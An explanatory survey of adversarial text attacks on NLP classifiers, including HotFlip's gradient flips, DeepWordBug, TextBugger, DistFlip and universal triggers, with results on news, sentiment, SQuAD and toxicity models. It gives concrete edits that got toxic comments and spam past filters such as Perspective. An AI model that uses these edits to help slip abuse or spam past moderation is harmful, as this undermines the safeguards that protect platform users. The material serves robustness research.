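# Adversarial text made by character flips and word substitutions, and the robustness benchmarks built from it

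## What an adversarial text example is and how an attack is put together

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The term comes from research on image classifiers, but text can be altered in the same way, sometimes by changing a single letter. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the South African township of Soweto, which was marking its 100th birthday "on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". A neural network that sorts news into four sections filed the item under World, with a probability of 57%. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the network filed it under Science/Technology, with a probability of 95%. A human reader would take the capital P for a typing error and still file the story under World.

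The network in this example is a text classifier, a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, usually by giving every label a probability and choosing the highest. Its loss measures how wrong it is on a given input, and is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. In the Soweto example, the loss (with natural logarithms) rises from 0.56 to at least about 3, because at most 5% of the probability remains for World. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each of the numbers it depends on. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to reduce the loss, but an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the input and use it to increase the loss.

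Text must be converted to numbers before a model can process it. A one-hot vector represents the character or word at a given position as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which it is. With a 26-letter alphabet, "d" is a list of 26 numbers with the 1 in fourth place. A word embedding is a shorter vector of decimal numbers that represents a word, and training places it near those of words used in similar ways. An attacker can use embeddings to find candidate synonyms. Another source is masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in a hidden word from its context and can therefore propose words that fit a given gap.

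### Why text differs from images

Attack methods for images do not carry over directly to text because text is discrete, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Pixel values are continuous, so a standard image attack can compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The change is too small to see. A letter, however, cannot move one hundredth of the way from "d" to "P". The attacker can add small amounts to a word's embedding, but the resulting vector generally does not correspond to any word.

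Ordinary character and word edits are also visible. A reader can spot a changed letter, and so can a spelling checker placed in front of the model. Some edits are harder to see. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, includes an attack that inserts invisible characters or replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

The most serious difference is that a one-word edit can change what a text means, whereas changing one pixel cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal. Deleting a "not", for example, can reverse a sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of the review "this was a good movie". If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad", the model should change its answer, because the correct label has changed. An edit counts only if a human would still give the text its original label, a requirement called label preservation.

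Two different texts are never truly indistinguishable, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes defining an adversarial example in text as an edit that fools the model and satisfies a stated set of linguistic constraints. In the paper's opening illustration, changing "film" to "films" in a one-line review flips the prediction of a BERT sentiment classifier. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) likewise takes unchanged meaning, rather than invisibility, as the usual limit on text attacks. A program can measure the distance between two images exactly, but whether two sentences mean the same thing is a matter of human judgment, which automatic attacks can only approximate.

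### What the attacker can see

Methods for finding an edit depend on what the attacker can get from the target model, the model under attack. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output probabilities. In the label-only setting, the model returns only its final answer. Recent papers often call the score-based setting "soft-label" and the label-only setting "hard-label", and use "black-box" for both.

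An attacker can learn much more from scores than from labels alone. With scores, an attacker can delete a word, see the probability of the correct label fall from 90% to 70%, and conclude that the word matters. With labels only, most trial edits leave the label unchanged and reveal little. Yet Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, note that most commercial interfaces provide no confidence scores, which makes the label-only setting the realistic one for many deployed systems. They also point out that each query, meaning one run of the target model on a candidate text, costs money, and that a stream of nearly identical inputs can expose the attacker. They report that TextFooler, a well-known score-based method that swaps words for synonyms, needs on average 110 queries for a movie review of about 20 words and 733 for one of about 215 words.

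An attacker who wants to avoid querying the target during the search can attack a surrogate model they have access to, then submit the finished text to the target. This works to the extent that examples transfer, meaning they succeed against models they weren't made for. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer as still underexplored for text. One obstacle is that different models split the same text into different units.

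Attacks on text classifiers are older than research on fooling neural networks, and their first targets were spam filters. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the contest as a game in which the spammer knows the filter completely and looks for the easiest change that gets a message through. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter. Their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* found that a spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the currently blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. With test messages that revealed only whether the filter blocked them, 30 words were enough. The spammer built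 a message that the filter only just classified as spam, then added candidate words one at a time and kept those that got it past the filter. In February 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) described attacks on a newly released service that scores comments for toxicity. Writing "st.upid" for "stupid" cut one comment's score from 86% to 2%, and putting spaces between the letters of "screw" cut another's from 79% to 17%. The researchers found these edits by trial and error, using only the score. Random misspellings were much less effective.

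Google's Jigsaw unit later rebuilt Perspective around a model that reads raw bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary, partly because misspellings and disguised words defeat fixed vocabularies. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports better resistance to such edits and calls the work ongoing. Hosseini and colleagues had also found that adding "not" before an insult barely lowered the score, and *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) found the same problem years later. That failure is the reverse of an adversarial example as defined above, because the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same. Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

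### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 there were many published attacks, each with its own code, test models and definition of an acceptable edit. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) described them all in one scheme that divides every attack into four parts.

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do; in a targeted attack the model has to output a particular label that the attacker chose in advance.
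- The transformation takes a text and generates candidate edits, for instance every version with one letter replaced or one word swapped for a synonym.
- The constraints throw out candidates that stray too far from the original, by limits on the number of changes, on new grammatical errors or on an automatic estimate of the change in meaning.
- The search method decides which of the remaining candidates to try, and in what order.

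In the Soweto example, the goal was any label other than World, and the transformation replaced one character with another. A constraint ruled out any change that produced a word already in the model's vocabulary, so "mooP" was allowed but a real word such as "moon", which could alter the sense, was not. The search was for the edits that would raise the loss most.

An attack needs a search method because there are too many combinations of edits to test them all on the model. If each of m words has k options, the text has k^m possible versions, so a 20-word review with five options per word has about 95 trillion. A greedy search ranks the words by their importance to the prediction and replaces them one at a time. Beam search keeps the best few partial solutions at each step and extends them. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of edited texts.

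The table shows how Morris and colleagues sort some well-known attacks. Besides HotFlip and TextFooler, it includes DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors; a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues; and BAE, which takes replacement words from BERT. All of them can be used for the untargeted goal.

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | Word swap chosen from the gradient | Embedding similarity, same part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
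| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Number of character edits | Greedy, by word importance |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Swap for a nearby word in an embedding space | Share of words changed, fluency under a language model, embedding distance | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Swap for a nearby word in an embedding space | Embedding distance, same part of speech, similarity of whole-sentence vectors | Greedy, by word importance |
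| BAE | Word proposed by BERT | Similarity of whole-sentence vectors | Greedy, by word importance |

HotFlip uses gradients, and most word-substitution methods do not. This matters to an attacker because HotFlip cannot run directly on a model that is available only through a web interface, while TextFooler can as long as the interface returns probabilities. Papers often group attacks by the size of the edit or the general style of search instead. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) lists HotFlip beside DeepWordBug as a character-level attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) puts HotFlip-style swaps in one class with swaps proposed by a masked language model, though it adds that only the HotFlip-style swaps need the model's parameters. Some word-substitution methods do use gradients. A2T, one of the 24 attacks from the literature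 in TextAttack's current collection, swaps words for synonyms but uses the gradient to decide which words to replace first.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds an edit that makes the model wrong. Inputs that the model already gets wrong do not count, as there is nothing left to flip. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy on the whole test set once every successful edit is in place. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly and an attack flips 720 of them. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The model still gets 180 items right, so its after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%. In general,

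after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Models can therefore rank differently on the two figures. A weaker model that starts at 60% accuracy and loses 70% of its correct answers also ends at 18%, although the attack succeeded against it less often.

Both figures depend on the attack and how many queries it makes, as well as on the model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler fooled the same BERT classifier on 14% of movie reviews with a limit of 50 queries per review, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150. A high after-attack accuracy may therefore mean only that the search stopped early. Constraints matter just as much. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks by success rate, because a higher rate can come from either a better search or looser rules about which edits are acceptable.

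The perturbation rate, the share of words or characters that an attack changed, is a rough measure of the damage to the text. The edit to the Soweto item changed one of 16 words, or 6%, but one of 98 characters, or 1%, so a reader needs to know which unit a paper uses. Guo and colleagues compared five label-only attacks on BERT that all began with the same random substitutions and then tried to repair the text while keeping the model wrong. With 50 queries per movie review, all five succeeded 91% of the time, but their average perturbation rates ranged from 14% to 31% of the words.

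## HotFlip: choosing edits from the gradient

HotFlip, the white-box method behind the Soweto example, finds damaging one-character edits without running the model on every candidate. A 200-character text in a 70-symbol alphabet allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 substitutions, and testing them all would take a separate run for each. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a single gradient computation can estimate how each substitution would change the loss, so the attacker only has to pick the one with the largest estimated increase.

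### The score of a single flip

We can write the text as a sequence of one-hot vectors, one per character, and let J be the model's loss on the correct label. A character-level network usually begins by multiplying each vector by a table of embeddings, which also works when the entries are fractions. J therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry, including those that are currently 0. The derivative for the letter b at position i, written ∂J/∂x_i(b), is the rate at which the loss would change if a little of b were mixed into that position. Real text can't contain a fraction of a letter, but backpropagation can still compute this derivative.

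A flip from a to b at position i takes the 1 out of a's entry and puts it into b's. As a vector v, the flip has −1 in a's entry at position i, +1 in b's entry at the same position, and 0 everywhere else in the text. The directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the input moves along v, is the dot product of the gradient with v. Since v has only two entries that are not 0, the dot product reduces to a subtraction:

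score(i, a → b) = ∇J · v = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

The score is the gradient at the new letter minus the gradient at the old one. HotFlip uses this rate to estimate how much the whole flip would change the loss, and picks the flip with the highest score.

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and the text is "ab". The gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.9) at the first position and (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) at the second, with the entries in alphabetical order. Four flips are possible.

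| Flip | New text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, a → b | bb | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| First letter, a → c | cb | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Second letter, b → a | aa | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Second letter, b → c | ac | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |

The best flip changes the first letter to c, with a score of 0.7. If the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and the estimate is right, this edit roughly halves p, because e^−0.7 is about 0.5. The flip to "bb" has a negative score, so it should make the model more confident in the correct label. All four scores come from one forward pass, which runs the model on "ab" to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

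### Insertions, deletions and several edits in a row

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as sequences of flips. Each word occupies a fixed number of slots, with padding after its last letter. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word one slot to the right, so turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips. The fourth slot changes from "t" to "!", and the fifth changes from padding to "t". Deleting a character shifts the rest of the word one slot to the left, so turning "lowered" into "owered" changes all seven slots, the last to padding.

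The raw score of a chain is the sum of the scores of its flips. A long chain moves the input further than a single flip, so HotFlip makes the scores comparable by dividing each one by the length of the chain's vector. Every flip adds one −1 and one +1 to the vector, which increases its squared length by 2, so a chain of N flips has length √(2N). The divisor is √2 for a single flip, 2 for "pas!t" and √14, or about 3.7, for "owered".

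One edit is often not enough. Each edit changes the gradient, so HotFlip recomputes it before choosing the next edit. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up their individual scores, each computed on the text just before that edit. With a beam of width b (b = 1 is greedy search), HotFlip computes a gradient for each of the b best sequences so far, extends them all by one edit and keeps the best b again, for at most r edits.

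This takes about b forward passes and b backward passes at each of r steps, or O(br) passes in total. Measuring the exact loss for every possible edit would take a forward pass for every combination of L positions and |V| characters in the alphabet, at every step and for every sequence in the beam, or O(brL|V|) passes. With b = 10, r = 10, L = 200 and |V| = 70, HotFlip needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while the exhaustive search needs about 1.4 million forward passes. The saving is a factor of L|V|, so it grows with the length of the text and is larger still for an attack on words, where |V| may be in the tens of thousands.

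### When the estimate misleads

The score assumes that the loss keeps its current slope all the way to the new text. This can be inaccurate because a neural network's loss is curved and a flip is not a small step. In the toy example, the loss might rise steeply at first on the way from "ab" to "cb" and then level off, for a real gain of 0.1. On the way to "aa", it might rise slowly at first and then steeply, for a real gain of 0.8. HotFlip would still choose "cb" because it uses only the initial slope. This kind of estimate is called a first-order Taylor approximation, and it is most accurate close to the starting point. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) that make language models malfunction, therefore looks for replacements in a small neighborhood of the current token.

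Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured the error by comparing the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the true ranking. They attacked search systems, which turn queries and documents into vectors and match them. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but an attacker who always picks the top-ranked token will usually miss the best swap. These figures are for tokens in one kind of model, and an alphabet of 70 characters has far fewer wrong candidates.

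The gradient is therefore more useful for narrowing down the possible flips than for choosing the best one. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on a classifier of toxic comments. Its variant, HotFlip+, uses the gradient to discard unpromising flips, then runs the model on many of the rest to measure their actual effect. It needed 3.2 flips per comment on average, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten, but each attack took almost three times as long.

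How the attacker builds the shortlist also matters. The version of HotFlip commonly used to attack search systems picks one random position at each step and shortlists tokens only for that position. Su and colleagues used the same number of candidates, 150, but took the top five at each of 30 positions. Their shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the random-position shortlist. This raised the success rate from 66% to 81% on one search model, but by only a few points or not at all on others. The original HotFlip compares all positions at every step, so it avoids this weakness. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a much faster version for attacking search systems, which averages the search queries first so that it needs one gradient per step instead of a batch.

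The owner of a model can also deliberately make its gradients misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a BERT classifier with a small second network. They trained the second network to give every label the same probability, so that it hardly affected the answer, but to have very steep gradients at irrelevant words. The merged model gave the same predictions as the original on 99% of sentiment items, but HotFlip used its first flips on stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") and needed more flips to change the prediction. In a second version, which drew the gradient to the first word of the text, the attack typically needed one extra flip. Before the merge, 31.7% of the sentiment items needed a single flip; afterwards, 31.4% needed two. A model can thus look robust to HotFlip although its predictions are as fragile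 as before, but this would not fool an attacker who queries the model instead of using its gradients.

### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items split equally among four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which uses filters to scan the letters of each word and build a vector for it, then a recurrent network to read the word vectors in order. The classifier was strong for its time, with an error of 8.27% on unaltered test items.

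The attack ran on a tenth of the test set with a beam width of ten. It could change at most 10% of the characters and could not turn a word into another word from the vocabulary. An edit counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong label at least a set probability. Even with that threshold at 0.9, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the items. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200, so the Soweto item, which took a single flip, needed unusually few edits. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially at high thresholds. An attacker who could only query the model with random character changes did much worse than either, but this was a weak comparison because the attacker had no way to tell which characters mattered.

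The model's word vectors suggest why changing so few characters is enough. After the flip from "local" to "loral", the words with the closest vectors included "moral" and "coral", but not "local". After the insertion that made "pas!t", they included "pasture" and "pastor". A model with a fixed word list would replace "loral" with a general marker for unknown words and lose the information. The character-level model computes a vector for any string of characters, and the vector for a misspelled word can be close to those of unrelated words.

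To test whether the edits misled people, the researchers showed crowd workers 600 news items that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, 150 from each class. HotFlip had altered half of them, causing the classifier to mislabel each one. At least three workers labeled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the labels in a task as coarse as choosing one of four news sections. It is weaker evidence that they preserved the detailed meaning, because a reader can recognize a sports story without understanding every word. Other researchers later collected human ratings of HotFlip's output.

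### Training on the flips

HotFlip takes little compute, so a developer can run it during training to teach the model to resist it, which is called adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced the compute further by using only flips. For each training text, they computed the gradient once and applied all the highest-scoring flips together, up to 20% of the characters, without a beam search. They compared this method with training that added small amounts of noise to the character embeddings and with training that used random character changes chosen by querying the model. The table shows each model's error on unaltered text and the success rate of a full HotFlip attack, again restricted to flips but with no confidence threshold.

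| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's flips gave the lowest figure in both columns, so on this dataset the gain in robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Adding noise to the embeddings helped less, perhaps because the noisy vectors do not correspond to real characters. If the success rate is a share of the correctly labeled items, after-attack accuracy rose from about 1.7% to about 28%, a large improvement but still far too low for a model exposed to attackers. The researchers attribute the remaining weakness to a mismatch between attacks, since the model was trained against a quick, one-step version of HotFlip and then tested against the beam search. Training and testing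 both used flips, so the results do not show whether the model also became better at handling insertions and deletions.

### Flipping words

The same formula works for whole words. Each position then has a one-hot vector as long as the vocabulary, and the score is the gradient at the new word minus the gradient at the old one. To keep the correct label from changing, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only under these conditions:

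- The embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.
- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The old word is not a stop word, because replacing one usually breaks the grammar.
- The new word is not another form of the old one. This rules out "film" to "films", the swap that fooled a BERT classifier in the illustration by Morris and colleagues.

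The attack targeted a convolutional sentiment classifier trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment. With one or two swaps per sentence, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test items the model classified correctly.

The rules account for much of this. Many words have no neighbor that passes all of them, and the similarity rule works directly against the search. By the chain rule, the gradient at a word's one-hot entry equals e · g, where e is that word's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The score of a swap is therefore

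(e_new − e_old) · g

A rule that keeps e_new close to e_old also keeps the score small if the model uses the same embeddings that the rule compares. Typos are not limited in this way, since "loral" can be far from "local" in the network's internal space even though a reader hardly notices the difference.

In one of the 41 examples, a review calls "Enigma" a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the model misclassify the review, which is plainly negative as a whole. The new word is more positive, but it only praises the title. Other swaps produce doubtful English, such as replacing "exudes" with "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who exudes no charm. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models. That conclusion holds for these rules and for one or two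 swaps, but it does not show that word-level models are robust in general. Methods with looser rules and more swaps per text have much higher success rates.

### A network that imitates HotFlip

HotFlip needs the target model's gradients, and it starts from scratch on every text, even if it has already attacked similar ones. Gil and colleagues addressed both problems by training a second neural network to predict which flip HotFlip would make.

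They first trained a surrogate model to recognize toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions that Alphabet had released. They then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set, flipping characters until the surrogate gave the correct label a probability below 15%. Each flip became one training example for the imitator. The input was the comment just before the flip, and the output was the position of the flipped character and the character that replaced it. This gave between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the version of HotFlip. The trained imitator, DistFlip, takes a comment as input and outputs a position and one of 96 characters. The attacker applies that flip and runs DistFlip again on the result. DistFlip chooses flips without computing gradients or using the target model.

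The best version of DistFlip needed an average of 5.05 flips per comment against the surrogate, compared with 4.6 for HotFlip with a beam of five, 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, and 56 for random flips. The averages are high because about 15% of the comments consist largely of repeated profanities, and the attack has to disguise each one. On the remaining 85%, DistFlip needed fewer than two flips. It was about 19 times as fast per attack as HotFlip with a beam of five and 39 times as fast as with a beam of ten.

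Gil and colleagues then tested DistFlip on Google's Perspective, whose parameters are not public. They used DistFlip to alter each of 136 toxic comments until the surrogate no longer classified it as toxic, then submitted the results to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, after an average of five flips per comment. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in one comment lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22. The researchers counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. By these thresholds, 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic".

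That figure includes comments whose rating only fell to uncertain, and an average of 0.67 suggests that many scores were close to the threshold, on one side or the other. The surrogate's training data also came from the company that runs Perspective, which probably helped the edits transfer. Even so, the attackers chose their edits without any feedback from Perspective, whereas Hosseini and colleagues had found theirs by watching the score. The edits hardly affected human readers. Annotators judged 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments to be toxic and 87.6% of altered ones, though the altered comments in this check came from a slightly weaker version of DistFlip than the one used against Perspective.

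### Universal triggers

HotFlip looks for an edit that works on one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of words that causes errors when an attacker adds it to almost any text. Someone with access to the model has to find such a trigger only once, and then anyone can paste it into a text.

The search begins with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss at each trigger position, averages it over the batch and scores every word in the vocabulary by (e_new − e_old) · g, as in word-level HotFlip. The loss measures the distance from a wrong label chosen by the attacker, so the search looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. For each position, it runs the model on the lowest-scoring words (20 in the sentiment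 attack) and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Then it moves to the next position and the next batch. Comparing the actual losses of several candidates, instead of simply taking the word with the best score, greatly improved the results.

**Sentiment.** The first target was a recurrent network trained on SST. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, since an attack that adds "awful" to a review would show little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. On positive reviews, a single word lowered accuracy to 46% and ten words lowered it to 13%.

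These results are informative because the attack could not use sentiment words. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the sentiment attack without this ban. The gradient search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Drawing words at random and keeping the trigger with the best loss cut it to 11%, so the gradient helped little on positive reviews. It helped more on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 9% with the gradient and 20% without it. They also filtered for grammar and fluency and got triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", with accuracies as low as 4%. A human reader may also stop seeing a review as positive when it opens with those words, in which case the model has not made a mistake.

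In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The search for a one-word trigger to put in front of the hypothesis used the gradients of two models and held back a third for testing. The trigger "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less on all three models, and one of them labeled 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions. On contradiction pairs, the triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

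This happens largely because the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses used certain words mostly for certain labels. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues found that they could choose attack words without the gradient. They ranked words by how much more often each appeared with the contradiction label than chance would predict, and put the top ones in front of entailment hypotheses. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%.

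An added word is more likely to change the correct label in this task than in sentiment analysis. "Nobody" is a negation, and even a word that is not a negation can add a claim that the premise does not support. Another trigger, "sad", made the model answer "neutral" for 94% of entailment pairs, which is a defensible answer if "sad" is read as describing someone in the sentence. The near-zero accuracies show that one word can override everything else in the pair, but the model was probably wrong less often than they suggest.

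In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, models answer a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. The attacker adds a trigger containing a false answer to the start of the paragraph, and succeeds if the model returns exactly that answer. The success rate is the share of all questions of a given type for which this happens, whether or not the model answered them correctly without the trigger. The false answers were a violent phrase for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on BiDAF, then tested them on three other models: QANet, a version of BiDAF with filters that scan the letters of each word, and a version that uses ELMo, a method for computing word vectors from context.

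| Question word | Questions | BiDAF, false answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet, full trigger | Letter-scanning model, full trigger | ELMo model, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 20.6% | 49.7% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 5.9% |

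The words around the false answer clearly matter on BiDAF. Transfer to other models is less consistent, and some of the apparent transfer does not come from the search. "january 2014" alone fooled the ELMo model on 26.5% of "when" questions, compared with 31.4% for the full trigger. The paper's best-known figure, that 72% of "why" questions received the violent answer, also comes from the ELMo model. The researchers got it by deleting words from the trigger while querying that model to see which deletions helped. The rate was 31.6% on BiDAF, the model whose gradients they had used.

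The triggers also showed that these models take a shortcut when choosing an answer. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", the triggers succeeded on BiDAF 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model was apparently picking a phrase of the right type in a familiar context and made little use of the rest of the question. The particular answer hardly mattered. With "los angeles" in place of "new york" and no new search, the "where" trigger succeeded 49.2% of the time.

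*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) and later papers used the same first-order estimate to search for prompts, the instructions or surrounding text that lead a language model to a particular answer.

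## Character edits found without gradients

Score-based character attacks do not use gradients. They test the words of a text one at a time, rank them by their effect on the model's output probabilities, and misspell those with the largest effect.

### DeepWordBug

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, called their attack DeepWordBug and tried four ways of scoring a word. Let F be the probability that the model gives to its original label. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the scores are:

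- Replace-1: F for the whole sentence, minus F for the sentence with a marker for an unknown word in place of "favorite".
- Temporal head: F for "This is definitely my favorite", minus F for "This is definitely my".
- Temporal tail: F for "favorite restaurant", minus F for "restaurant".
- Combined: the head score plus λ times the tail score, where the attacker chooses the weight λ.

DeepWordBug then goes down the ranking and gives each word one random misspelling. It can swap two adjacent letters (so that "Team" becomes "Taem"), substitute a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). The attacker sets a limit on the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the altered one. A swap counts as two edits and the others count as one. The attack continues until it reaches the limit, without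 checking whether the model is already wrong.

Scoring therefore uses almost all the queries. With Replace-1, a 40-word text takes 41 queries, one for the original and one for each word. Gao and colleagues state only that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the text's length, and they report no measured counts.

They tested the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and emails, with a limit of 30 edits. The temporal tail score worked best against a recurrent network that reads words, removing 68% of its accuracy on average. Replace-1 worked best against a convolutional network that reads characters, removing 49%. Misspelling randomly chosen words removed only 7% and 11%, respectively. Ranking words by the size of their gradient also did worse than the best scores, even though it requires white-box access. Misspelling a word changes the input too much for the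 gradient to be reliable, a limitation that HotFlip's estimates share.

Thirty edits is a generous limit for short texts. Accuracy on AG's News fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, but its items average 41 words, so the attack could misspell about three-quarters of the words in a typical item. The Enron emails average 190 words, so the same limit covers about 16% of a typical email.

### TextBugger

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) compares different misspellings of the same word, which DeepWordBug does not do. It uses five kinds of edit, shown here on the word "foolish".

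| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete an inner letter | folish |
| Swap two adjacent inner letters | fooilsh |
| Substitute a look-alike character or a neighboring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute a word with a nearby embedding | silly |

The score-based version works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and run the model on each one alone. Drop the sentences that get a different label from the whole document, and sort the rest by the model's confidence.
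2. In each remaining sentence, delete every word in turn and rank the words by how far the probability of the correct label falls.
3. Starting with the top word, try all five edits and keep the one that lowers this probability most.
4. Stop when the label changes. Give up if the similarity between the sentence vectors of the original and edited texts drops to 0.8 or below.

The white-box version replaces the first two steps with a derivative. It computes how fast the probability of the correct label changes with each word's vector, then ranks the words by that rate.

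Li and colleagues ran the score-based version and DeepWordBug against commercial services. The first four rows of the table cover IMDB movie reviews, which average about 215 words, and the last covers toxic comments. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every row.

| Service | DeepWordBug success | Seconds per text | TextBugger success | Seconds per text | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
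| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 267 | 70.1% | 33 | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 691 | 97.1% | 99 | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 182 | 100% | 23 | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 44 | 100% | 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 400 | 60.1% | 103 | 5.6% |

These figures apply to the services as they were in 2018, and the owners told the researchers they would fix the problem. The paper gives times instead of query counts, so the cost of an attack is hard to work out.

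Crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered ones. However, *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that in its own tests TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. On a set of Twitter messages, the attack also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses, and a spam message with a broken link is of little use to the spammer even if it passes the filter.

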